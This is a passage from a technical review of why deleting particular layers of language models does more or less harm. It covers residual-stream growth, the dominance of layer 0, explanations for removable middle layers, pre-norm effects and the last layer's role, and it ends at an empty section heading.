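Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, use this geometry to explain why deep layers often have little effect. The stream tends to get longer as layers add to it. For a stream x and an update u, the squared length afterwards is

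‖x + u‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·u + ‖u‖²

An update u that is perpendicular to the stream x always makes the stream longer. The stream gets shorter only if the update points backwards strongly enough that x·u is less than −‖u‖²/2. Figliolia and Millidge argue that layers are unlikely to do this consistently in a space with many dimensions. Each layer also takes the stream as its input, so its output often points partly in the same direction, especially early in training.

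*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) considers a simple case in which L layers add independent random vectors of length 1 to the residual stream. The expected squared length of their sum is L, so the stream's length grows roughly as the square root of depth. The next layer would need an output of length √L to overwrite what is already there.

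As a baseline for how much position could explain, suppose that the embedding and the outputs of 12 layers all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Layer 0 turns the residual stream by 45°, layer 1 by 35°, layer 2 by 30° and layer 11 by 16°. If the other layers' outputs stayed the same, deleting layer 0 would turn layer 1's input by 45° and layer 2's by 35°, and the error would keep shrinking, reaching 17° at layer 11. Deleting layer 1 would not change layer 1's input but would cause the same errors from layer 2 onwards.

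In this baseline, deleting layer 0 does only modestly more damage than deleting a later layer. The final stream is a sum of 13 perpendicular vectors of equal length, so deleting any one layer turns it by the same 16°. Deleting an early layer does more damage only because more layers then receive an altered input.

### Layer 0 in real models

Basu and colleagues found that layer 0 of GPT-2 Small multiplies the squared length of the stream by about 123, compared with 2 in the baseline with equal lengths. If layer 0's output is perpendicular to its input, the layer turns the stream by about 85°, so deleting it gives layer 1 an input nearly perpendicular to its usual one.

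This makes the first two rows of the table above relevant to GPT-2 Small. An update of length 2 would turn a stream of length 1 by 63° before layer 0, but by only 10° after layer 0 had lengthened the stream to about 11. So stream length, unlike downstream reach, can produce a sudden drop between the first layer and the next.

However, the size of that drop depends on the lengths of the embedding vectors and of layer 0's outputs, which come from training, not position. The drop is smaller in Qwen3.5-0.8B, even though layer 0 is in the same place in both models. Going by the lengths that Borobia and colleagues measured, Qwen3.5-0.8B's layer 0 would turn the stream by 63° and its other layers by 27° to 31° on average, if their outputs were perpendicular to the stream.

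### Growth through the rest of the network

After the first layer, growth in the residual stream does not always make later layers less influential. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the stream's length in a range of models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, reaching nearly five times its length at layer 5.

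With steady growth of this kind, later layers write longer vectors, in proportion to the stream's length. By the formula for squared length, perpendicular updates would have to be about 30% as long as the stream to produce 4.5% growth, and each would turn the stream by 17°, whether at layer 10 or layer 40. Updates pointing in the stream's direction would need to be only 4.5% as long as the stream, but they wouldn't turn it. Growth in length alone therefore does not show that deep layers have less effect on the stream's direction.

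The growth also dilutes what early layers have written. If no later layer changes it, a vector that layer 5 adds to GPT-2 XL's stream has only about a fifth of its initial share of the stream by layer 41. In this respect, growth favours the late layers, whose contributions soon reach the unembedding. Early layers have to influence the output mainly through later layers that read their contributions while these are still prominent. McGrath and colleagues found the same division between indirect and direct effects in their ablations of a Chinchilla model.

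The stream's growth varies from model to model. In GPT-2 Small and an even smaller model derived from it, the stream's length grew faster than exponentially. In some models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, it fell in places. Heimersheim and Turner had expected the length always to grow, because each layer receives only a normalised copy of the stream, which makes it hard for the layer to produce a vector of the right length to cancel something in the stream. They suggest that these models may have learned to predict the stream's length well enough to cancel parts of it.

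Averages over tokens can also mislead, because the first token of a text often has a much longer stream than the rest. Baroni and colleagues found that attention in layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium increased the length of the first token's stream from about 500 to 3,600. If the other tokens in a ten-token prompt had streams of length 400, including the first token would raise the average from 400 to 720. Heimersheim and Turner left the first token out of their averages.

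### How much of the growth is learned

Adding vectors tends to lengthen the residual stream in any network, but Heimersheim and Turner found signs that training had increased this growth in GPT-2 XL. The matrices that determine what attention heads write grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When they gave the MLPs random vectors of a fixed size, the outputs still grew at the usual rate from layer 30 to layer 43. Since these inputs did not depend on depth, the growth must come at least partly from the weights.

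The MLP test is limited because its random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real streams did and produced outputs that were much too large. No single set of MLP weights grew at the expected rate either. Heimersheim and Turner's preferred explanation for the growth, which they call a guess, is that normalisation makes old information hard to delete but easy to outweigh with slightly larger vectors.

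Franke and colleagues reached a similar view of where the growth comes from. In a GPT-style model with half a billion parameters, they found that the residual stream entering deeper layers had a larger norm. Training penalises large weights, so they think the larger outputs probably come from the learned scale γ in the normalisation before each part of a layer.

The same penalty could also stop deep layers from keeping up with the stream's growth. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a pre-norm layer has to write longer vectors as the stream grows, and that the penalty discourages the large weights this requires. A layer's input also doesn't include the length of a particular token's stream, so the layer can match that length only on average.

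Their norm-agnostic model removes this dependence by tracking the stream's length separately and making each layer mainly rotate the stream's direction. As intended, layers at every depth contributed about equally. The standard models in their tests had streams up to 120 times as long as this model's. The norm-agnostic model also trained better than an ordinary transformer, and its advantage increased with depth, which suggests that the stream's length limits deep layers. Deleting the layers of such a model one at a time would test whether layer 0 is still special when its output cannot be much larger than the embedding.

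### The error ratio ρ

An early deletion could do more harm because the error grows as it passes through the network. The ratio ρ, with which Basu and colleagues looked for removable layers, tests this for a small error added to the embedding. It depends on how fast the error grows compared with the stream:

ρ = (growth in the error's length)² / (growth in the stream's length)²

If the error doubles in length while the stream triples, ρ is 4/9, or about 0.44, so the error makes up a smaller part of the stream even though it has grown.

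In GPT-2 Small, layer 0 has a ρ of 0.25. The squared length of the stream grows by a factor of 123, so the squared length of the error grows by a factor of 0.25 × 123, or about 31. The error becomes about 5.5 times as long and the stream about 11 times as long, so the error's relative length halves. Every later ρ in this model is also below 1, and the highest is 0.96. Measuring ρ as well as the stream's length therefore shows that no layer in GPT-2 Small amplifies errors faster than the stream grows.

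This counts against a simple cascade in which small early errors grow until they ruin the output. Damage to the early layers of GPT-2 Small does the most harm, even though by this measure they should be the safest place for an error of a given relative size, because the most layers remain to shrink it. Basu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.85 between how much the later layers would shrink an error made at a given layer and how much compressing that layer raised perplexity. If shrinking protected the model, this correlation should have been negative. Basu and colleagues regard it as support for their measure, though they note that layer 0 may be driving it.

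Basu and colleagues suggest that damage to layer 0's MLP is so harmful because the error arises after the strongest damping stage, which is layer 0 itself. That explanation does not hold for Llama-2-7B, where layer 0 has a ρ of 9.41 and so makes the relative length of an error about three times as large. Deleting layer 0 is catastrophic in both models, even though the layer shrinks errors in one and enlarges them in the other.

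Other models fall between these extremes. Errors shrank at 17 of the 31 steps measured in Mistral-7B, where the highest ρ was 1.14, and at 18 of 35 in Qwen3-8B, where it was 1.33. In GPT-2 Medium, errors shrank at 21 of 23 steps, but the last layer had a ρ of 2.05. Basu and colleagues attribute this high value to an unusually large attention output in that layer.

All of these measurements use small errors, at most a tenth of the stream's length. If layer 0's output in GPT-2 Small is perpendicular to the embedding, it makes up 99% of the squared length of the stream that leaves the layer. Deleting it is a large error, and how later layers handle small errors is weak evidence of how they will respond to it.

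### Transformers and state-space models

If position caused the pattern, layer 0 should dominate to a similar degree in other networks with a residual stream. Abbes and colleagues compared ten transformers with four Mamba models, which are state-space models that carry information from earlier tokens in a running state instead of using attention. Mamba layers also add their outputs to a residual stream, so the path count and the downstream formula apply to them too.

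For ten tasks, including math, coding and multiple-choice questions, they skipped each layer in turn and recorded the increase in loss, which they call the layer's necessity. The layer-0 share is layer 0's necessity divided by the total for all layers. It averaged 0.62 in the transformers and 0.19 in the Mamba models.

They also fine-tuned each model on the tasks and measured how much the weights in each layer changed, which they call plasticity. They computed the rank correlation between the two measures across layers. A negative correlation means that fine-tuning tends to change a layer more when deleting it does less damage. The table shows this correlation with and without layer 0. It also compares layer 0's share of the damage with the share it would have if every layer were equally necessary.

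| Model | Layers | Layer-0 share | Multiple of an equal share | Correlation | Correlation without layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 0.89 | 25 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 0.94 | 26 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.61 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.60 | 22 | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 0.60 | 24 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 0.60 | 38 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
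| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.32 | 5 | −0.74 | −0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.49 | 14 | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.54 | 17 | −0.62 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 0.61 | 49 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 0.30 | 7 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Mamba-370M | 48 | 0.29 | 14 | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| Mamba-790M | 48 | 0.09 | 4 | +0.25 | +0.26 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 64 | 0.07 | 4 | +0.28 | +0.29 |

Layer 0 has more than an equal share in every model, including the Mamba models, so some effect of position may be common to both designs. But its share can differ by about a factor of three between transformers with the same kind of layer in that position. It is 0.94 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.2-1B, which is close to the 0.30 in the smallest Mamba model.

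Layer 0 can be important even when its share is low. Suppose that deleting layer 0 of a 28-layer model raises the loss by 8, and deleting any other layer raises it by 0.1. Layer 0's share is then 0.75. If deleting any other layer raised the loss by 0.3 instead, the share would fall to 0.50, even though deleting layer 0 would be just as harmful. Some of the contrast may arise because Mamba models depend more on their other layers. In the 370-million-parameter Mamba, the most harmful deletions typically include layers 39 and 45 to 47 as well as layer 0. An earlier study found layer 39 essential for keeping track of names, and these results suggest that it is important for other tasks too.

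### What remains without layer 0

Leaving layer 0 out of the rankings changed the average correlation from −0.39 to −0.35 in the eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, while the average in the Mamba models stayed at +0.24. Abbes and colleagues conclude that layer 0 alone does not explain the difference between the two families.

Removing layer 0 from a rank correlation is a weaker test of its importance than it seems. The correlation counts layer 0 as one item among 16 to 80, even when it accounts for 94% of the damage, so removing it can rarely change the correlation much. The result shows that the families differ in how the remaining layers are ordered, but the correlation depends on fine-tuning as well as deletion. The result does not show that the remaining early layers are nearly as necessary as layer 0.

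In the two largest transformers, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation is close to zero, but layer 0 still dominates under deletion. Its shares are 0.60 and 0.61, about the same as in the models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Abbes and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation mainly to plasticity. In Qwen3-32B, for example, fine-tuning changed a group of early layers as well as the late ones.

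### Architecture and position

A consistent difference between transformers and Mamba models would suggest that their architecture affects how much they depend on layer 0. Abbes and colleagues propose that every Mamba layer reads the current token through a learned gate, so no single layer has to introduce the input. But a Mamba layer gets the current token from the residual stream, just as a transformer layer does. Mamba's running state carries information between tokens within a layer, so it does not give deeper layers separate access to the embedding.

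The comparison between Mamba models and transformers also cannot isolate the effect of position, because layer 0 comes first in both. The two families differ in architecture and in what the models learned with it. For example, a Mamba layer has no separate MLP, so it cannot divide its work the way GPT-2's layer 0 does. The models also differ in depth, training data and size. The largest Mamba model in the main comparison has 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest transformer has 70 billion.

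A hybrid model avoids some of these differences. Zamba2-2.7B has 45 Mamba layers and 9 layers with attention, all trained together. The attention layers make up 16.7% of the total but account for only 10.4% of the necessity. However, the first attention layer is layer 6, so the importance of layer 0 counts towards the Mamba total even if it comes from the layer's position rather than its type.

Abbes and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which they would train a transformer that receives the embedding again at every layer but is otherwise unchanged. If the early layers matter because they alone introduce the input, the negative correlation between necessity and plasticity should weaken or disappear. They call this the strongest test of their theory, but they have not run it. Measuring the layer-0 share in the same model would show whether layer 0 still dominates when every layer receives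 the raw embedding.

Even that experiment would change what the layers learn, because training would adapt them to the new inputs. To separate position from learned function, researchers need to keep the architecture fixed and vary what the layers have learned, for example by deleting the same layers from an untrained copy of the network.

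## Why can middle layers be removed at little cost?

The first layer stands out partly because deleting most other layers has so little effect. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for this. They lead to different predictions, but more than one can be true of the same model.

| Explanation | Why one deletion costs little | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | The next layer gets a slightly worse version of its usual input | The first layer is an exception, because it makes the estimate that the others refine |
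| Ensemble | Many other paths still lead to the output | Damage grows smoothly as more layers go |
| Self-repair | Later components offset part of the loss | The prediction changes by less than the layer's direct effect |

### Refining a shared estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed iterative refinement to explain deletions in image classifiers. They divide a residual network into stages, each of which ends where the stream changes its dimensions. The first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features. Later blocks improve the estimate without changing what each number stands for. If a_k is a feature's value after block k, and A is the value it is heading towards, then on average over many inputs

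E[a_k − A] = 0

An estimate can be wrong for a particular image, but it isn't systematically too high or too low, so what each later block adds must average zero across images.

Suppose A is 10 for one image, and four blocks produce 7, 11, 9.5 and 10 as successive estimates of A. Removing the third block gives the fourth a worse estimate to refine, 11 instead of 9.5, whereas removing the first leaves the second with no estimate to refine.

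Greff and colleagues tested this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network. In three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the blocks underestimated the features. The test is easy to pass, however, because A is unknown and the researchers presumably used each stage's final output in its place, which would force the error to zero at the last block whatever the blocks compute.

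A transformer's residual stream keeps the same dimensions throughout, so the layers have no obvious stages. But Belrose and colleagues found that every layer of Pythia 6.9B slightly improves the prediction, which is consistent with the idea that layers gradually refine it.

### Many paths to the output

Veit and colleagues compared their residual network to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble gets worse gradually as it loses members, and their network's error also rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks at random.

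The finding that most of the gradient comes from short paths is based on a test that sent the gradient back through k randomly chosen blocks and bypassed the rest. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially with k. Paths through more than about 20 blocks therefore contributed very little, even though more than 95% of all paths pass through 19 to 35 of the 54 blocks.

Deleting one block removes half of all paths, but only about 19% of the paths that pass through 10 of the 54 blocks, because any given block is in 10 out of 54 of those paths. If short paths like these also contribute most of the output, a deletion does less harm than the loss of half of all paths suggests. However, Veit and colleagues measured the paths' gradients, not their contributions to the output.

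Greff and colleagues object that the ensemble account doesn't explain how a layer can work when its input changes from path to path. Refinement could explain this, since every path would carry an estimate of the same features. In that sense, the two explanations support each other.

### Averaging or smooth refinement

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for signs of each explanation in language models. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the residual stream by nearly a right angle. For 99.6% of tokens, each middle layer turned it by a similar angle, roughly 26°. The remaining tokens, mostly the first in a document, hardly changed in the middle layers.

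In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer made a smaller turn, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, while the first and last layers still made large ones. This suggests that extra middle layers split up the same processing instead of adding new stages.

Averaging and smooth refinement would both produce smaller steps in deeper models. But under smooth refinement, neighbouring layers should change the residual stream in similar directions, and in Pythia their outputs were only weakly correlated.

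The two accounts also differ in how much extra depth should help. If L layers estimate the same thing with independent errors, the error of their average shrinks as 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it should fall as 1/L. In small networks that Liu and colleagues trained to imitate a smooth process, the part of the loss that depends on depth fell much faster, as about 1/L³. They also fitted the losses of around 200 models from the Chinchilla study and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which favours averaging because it is close to the predicted exponent of 1.

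In a model of this kind with 40 equally good layers, deleting one multiplies the variance of the average error by 40/39, an increase of 2.6%.

The evidence for averaging is indirect. Small networks that had not finished learning a smooth process also gave exponents near 1, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. They reject only refinement along a smooth path, not Greff and colleagues' version, which requires corrections to average zero but not to point in similar directions.

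Different groups of middle layers could estimate different things. Liu and colleagues corrupted the landmark's embeddings in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored Pythia-12B's original residual stream at one token and layer at a time. Restoring it at layers in two separate groups helped recover "Seattle". The earlier group seemed to retrieve information about the landmark, and the later one to extract the city. Layers could still average their estimates within each group.

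### Partial repair by later components

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

A logit is a token's score before softmax. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

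Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on ordinary text, but it was partial and noisy. The amount for a single head varied widely from token to token, and some ablations even improved the prediction. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token did not clearly indicate how much ablating the head would change the logit.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and all the remaining contributions grow:

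change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

This formula applies when the ablation doesn't change any other component's output. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the missing head.

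Normalisation made up for around 30% of each head's direct effect on average, measured on the tokens where that effect was largest. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap the percentage for each token between 0 and 100. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

The ablation method also matters. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, substituting output from other text reduced S on 91% of the tokens examined, while zeroing the output reduced it on all of them. Layer deletion also replaces an output with zero, so it may cause more of this passive repair than other ablations.

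Other repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of an attention head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the neurons that did most of the repair varied from prompt to prompt.

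These results show that a component can contribute more than the small loss measured after its removal suggests. They don't show how much self-repair compensates for removing a whole middle layer, because a layer contains many heads and an MLP, and much of its effect may be indirect.

### Copying the central layer

The middle layers don't seem to all do the same thing, since one can't stand in for the others. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun and colleagues replaced a run of middle layers in Llama-2-7B with copies of layer 16. This did more harm than any other change they tried, including skipping the same layers, and performance quickly fell to the level of guessing. They found the same result in BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions.

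Running the middle layers in reverse or random order did less harm than skipping them. So did running them in parallel on the same input and averaging their results, except on math word problems. The layers can therefore contribute something useful even when their inputs come from the wrong place. (Pythia 6.9B was less tolerant of changes in order.)

Removable layers can still do different things, which may be why replacing them with copies of one layer does so much harm. Five perpendicular updates of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2.24, whereas five copies of one update add up to length 5. Sun and colleagues found signs that copied layers overshoot in this way. When they skipped five middle layers, the residual streams at different depths were about as similar to one another as in the intact model. When they used copies of the central layer instead, the streams became less similar,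 and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers.

The result rules out a simple form of refinement in which every middle layer applies the same self-correcting step. The middle layers could still act as an ensemble, because averaging helps only when the members make different errors.

### The halfway point in Llama 3.1 70B

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured how much each of the 80 layers in Llama 3.1 70B adds to the residual stream, mostly using ten math word problems from GSM8K. For each layer, the length of the vector it adds was divided by the length of the residual stream vector it receives. This relative contribution was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers.

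The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. Before the midpoint, many layers added vectors that pointed partly against the residual stream, which suggests that they were erasing information. After the midpoint, the updates pointed partly along the stream, so they increased its length more than they changed its direction. This helps explain why pruning methods that score layers by change in direction tend to remove deep layers.

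Csordás and colleagues then skipped each layer and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed, relative to their original length. They recorded the largest change across tokens and prompts. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later layers, while skipping one in the second half affected them much less. Yet layers in the second half mattered about as much as those in the first for the model's output probabilities. Layers in the second half seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

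This also limits how much later layers can actively repair a deletion in the second half, because their outputs hardly change. A small change in the right direction could still help, and repair through the final normalisation doesn't depend on those layers.

Another experiment skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on predictions for later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half barely changed those predictions, except for a few layers at the top. So the second half mostly adjusts the prediction for the current token, while the first half also prepares information that later tokens use.

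The model did not appear to use its later layers more for harder math problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had more effective layers, but the effective share of all layers remained stable. Training a model to write long chains of reasoning did not increase that share.

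### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that pre-norm training makes deep layers ineffective. (They are a different group from the one behind the *Painters* study.) Because of the normalisation, a layer responds less to a small change when the stream's standard deviation σ is large. With J_l for the layer's Jacobian, the derivative of the outgoing stream with respect to the incoming one is

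I + J_l, where J_l shrinks roughly as 1/σ

As the stream grows with depth, J_l gets smaller and the derivative approaches the identity matrix I. Sun, Song and colleagues prove that if σ² grows exponentially, a small change at the first layer has an effect on the final output that stays below a fixed limit, however many layers the model has. The proof assumes that the streams and weights are independent and normally distributed, which is unlikely to hold after training.

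A small J_l is not enough to ensure that deleting a layer does little harm. A layer that always added the same large vector would have a Jacobian of zero, but deleting it could still do great harm. The layer's output must also be small relative to the residual stream or have little effect on the prediction. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' contributions are smaller relative to the stream.

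Better evidence comes from two models with 130 million parameters that differ only in whether they use pre-norm or post-norm. In the pre-norm model, deleting almost any layer after the first barely reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy. The post-norm model showed the opposite pattern. *Mix-LN* (2024) reports the same kind of comparison, in which removing early layers such as 0 to 7 from the post-norm model had little effect on performance, while layers 9 to 11 were critical.

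Normalisation can therefore reverse which end of a network is easier to prune. However, the models were small, and models of that size have little accuracy to lose on ARC-Easy. Guessing gives about 25%, and a pre-norm model about twice as large scored only 40% even after fine-tuning.

### Does the proposed fix make deep layers harder to remove?

Sun, Song and colleagues propose a fix called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l, counting layers from 1. This halves the fourth layer's input and divides the sixteenth's by four. The scaling also limits the growth of the residual stream, so it need not weaken deep layers further. In the 130-million-parameter model, the variance at the last layer stayed near 25, compared with up to 175 without the fix.

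Models trained with the fix also predicted text better. In a model with a billion parameters, perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71. In a 130-million-parameter model, deleting deep layers lowered accuracy more with the fix than without it, and the damage was spread more evenly across the layers.

Larger models trained on more text did not show the same benefit. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens. At the larger size, the loss was 1.97 with LayerNorm Scaling and 1.96 without it. At both sizes, LayerNorm Scaling shifted computation to earlier layers. The models reached their final predictions sooner, and skipping late layers accounted for a smaller share of the total effect on future tokens.

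The fix, LayerNorm Scaling, also works poorly in very deep models. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse as depth increased beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers.

Kapl and colleagues had more success by starting with a shallow model and repeatedly inserting copies of its middle layers, four at a time. The copies then diverged as training continued. The resulting 24-layer models had about the same loss as the ordinary model, but skipping their late layers did much more harm. On a task that asks for the value of a variable, the ordinary model reached nearly its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

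All of these models were pre-norm, so pre-norm alone does not determine how easily the late layers can be removed. Swapping whole blocks of layers harmed the grown models less than the ordinary model, even though the grown models depended more on their late layers, so a model that is robust to layer reordering may still be sensitive to layer deletion.

### Cheap to delete but not idle

If deleting a layer barely hurts performance on a test, either the rest of the model can largely replace that layer or the layer makes only a small correction on that test. The layer may still contribute. In the averaging example, all 40 layers contribute equally. Deleting any one raises the error variance by only 2.6%, so each looks dispensable when tested alone, but deleting 20 doubles the variance.

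The measured effect of deleting layers also depends on the test, since pruned models can keep their multiple-choice scores while losing much of their ability to solve math problems. Deleting a layer that did nothing would not lower scores on any test, whether it was deleted alone or with other such layers.

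## Why does the last layer matter in some models and not in others?

Deleting the last layer does almost no harm in Pythia 6.9B, but it sharply raises Llama-2-7B's perplexity and was among the most harmful deletions in Qwen3-8B on math word problems. Because no layers follow the last one, the harm in these two models can't come from changing what other layers receive.

### From the last layer to the output

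Write x for the residual stream entering the last layer, f for what the layer adds and U for the unembedding. The scores for the next token are then

scores = U · LN(x + f)

as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. Deleting the last layer leaves U · LN(x), and no later layer can make up for the loss.

The final normalisation still reacts. Rushing and Nanda's formula for ablating a head applies here too, because no other component's output changes. Rearranged, and leaving aside the constant offset β, it is

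new score = (S/S′) × (old score − the last layer's contribution)

where S and S′ are the numbers that the normalisation divides by before and after the deletion.

Suppose the last layer raises the right token's score from 12 to 15 and lowers its closest rival's from 11 to 10. Deleting the layer returns the scores to 12 and 11, but they are then multiplied by S/S′. If S/S′ is 1.25, they become 15 and 13.75. If these are the only two tokens, the right one's probability falls from 99% to 78%, although its score is the same as before the deletion.

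The last layer can change the probabilities even by writing in a direction that the unembedding ignores. Such an update lengthens the stream, which shrinks every score and makes the model less confident. Deleting the layer then makes the model more confident.

All of this applies to the last layer of any pre-norm model, so it cannot explain why deleting that layer degrades Llama-2-7B but not Pythia 6.9B. The difference has to come from what the layer writes to the residual stream and how well the unembedding can use the stream without that output.

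### How large is the last update?

In many models the last layer changes the stream a great deal. Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, compared each layer's output with the previous layer's in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Similarity rose with depth until the last layer, where it was lowest. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) calls this large change at the last layer a jump, and reports that on 100 passages from LAMBADA the final layer moved the stream much further than the middle layers.

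Lad and colleagues measured the length of the MLP outputs in 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, and in every model it peaked in the final layers. Part of this rise may only match the growth of the residual stream, but in Llama 3.1 70B the last few layers also contribute more, relative to the stream's size, than the layers just before them.

In Llama-2, the late layers as a group do little, but the very last one is an exception. This pattern can reconcile the results above with older observations that seem to contradict them. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) cites observations that the last layers often barely update the residual stream, because earlier layers have already determined the prediction.

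Some of the measured jump could also come from the final normalisation. Its learned scale γ multiplies each entry of the vector by a different number, which can change the vector's direction. For example, γ = (1, 3) turns (1, 1) into (1, 3), a rotation of 27°. Widely used software applies this normalisation before returning the last layer's output, and Tyukin and colleagues don't specify whether they compared the output before or after it.

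The size of a layer's update alone is a poor guide to how much deleting the layer harms the model. Liu and colleagues report that the last layer of Pythia-410M turns the residual stream by nearly a right angle. Yet deleting the last layer of the larger Pythia 6.9B hardly changes the loss. These results come from different models, so they don't prove the point.

### Converting, correcting or suppressing

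The last layer may matter because it finishes converting a general representation into scores for specific tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, this conversion starts much earlier. Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and found that its predictions began to approach the model's final ones around the middle of the network. The overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the model's final top five rose sharply from about the same depth. Lad and colleagues found a similar start near the midpoint in their models.

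Another possibility is that the last layer corrects the layer before it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, their cosine similarity was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, so each layer partly cancelled what the previous one had added. Random vectors of 4,096 numbers would have similarities near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.016.

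If a middle layer is deleted, the next layer may have less to reverse, which would offset part of the loss. No later layer corrects the last layer's output, and if the last layer is deleted, nothing corrects the second-to-last layer's output either. This might make the last layer matter more in the five families than in the other two, but cosine similarities alone can't establish that.

Lad and colleagues propose a third role, residual sharpening, in which the final layers remove features that are no longer needed and lower the scores of improbable tokens. Their evidence comes mainly from individual MLP neurons. This fits at least Llama-2-7B, where most of the damage from deleting the last layer comes from losing its MLP rather than its attention.

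Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding gives one number per vocabulary token, which tells how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score. For some neurons, nearly all of these numbers are close to zero and a few are extreme. Lad and colleagues call such a neuron a prediction neuron if the extreme values are mostly positive, and a suppression neuron if they are mostly negative. (In statistical terms, both have high kurtosis, but they have opposite skew.)

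Prediction neurons first appear around the middle of the network, are most common at about 85% of its depth, and become rarer in the last tenth. Suppression neurons become much more common near the end and eventually outnumber prediction neurons. Over this last tenth, the logit lens predictions keep getting closer to the model's final predictions, in some models faster than before.

### How strong is the evidence for sharpening?

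Lad and colleagues tested whether these neurons carry useful information in GPT-2 XL. They gave the model 24 tokens of context and trained simple classifiers on the activity of 32 neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model. Groups of prediction neurons did even better. A classifier can show that a neuron's activity contains the information, but not that the model's prediction depends on it.

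In a second experiment, Lad and colleagues picked five consecutive layers and ran each one twice in a row (5, 5, 6, 6, and so on). Repeating layers in the second half of a model lowered the entropy of its final predictions. Repeating layers about 80% to 90% of the way through also improved accuracy on benchmarks.

This result supports the idea that late layers make predictions more confident, but it doesn't show that they do so by suppression. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 3 to one token's score gives the same probabilities as subtracting 3 from all the others. The experiment also repeated five layers at once, so it can't isolate the last one's effect.

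The neuron counts have a similar weakness. They are based on the weights, so they don't measure how often a neuron is active. A more direct test would be to zero only the suppression neurons in the last layer and compare the damage with that from deleting the whole layer.

The Phi models suggest a link between neuron counts and pruning results. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons per layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, several times the shares in GPT-2 and Pythia. Phi-2 is also one of the models in which Gromov and colleagues found that the last few layers, not just the final one, seemed important. But their evidence was the angle by which those layers rotated the residual stream, and a single model could match by chance.

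### The same top token with different probabilities

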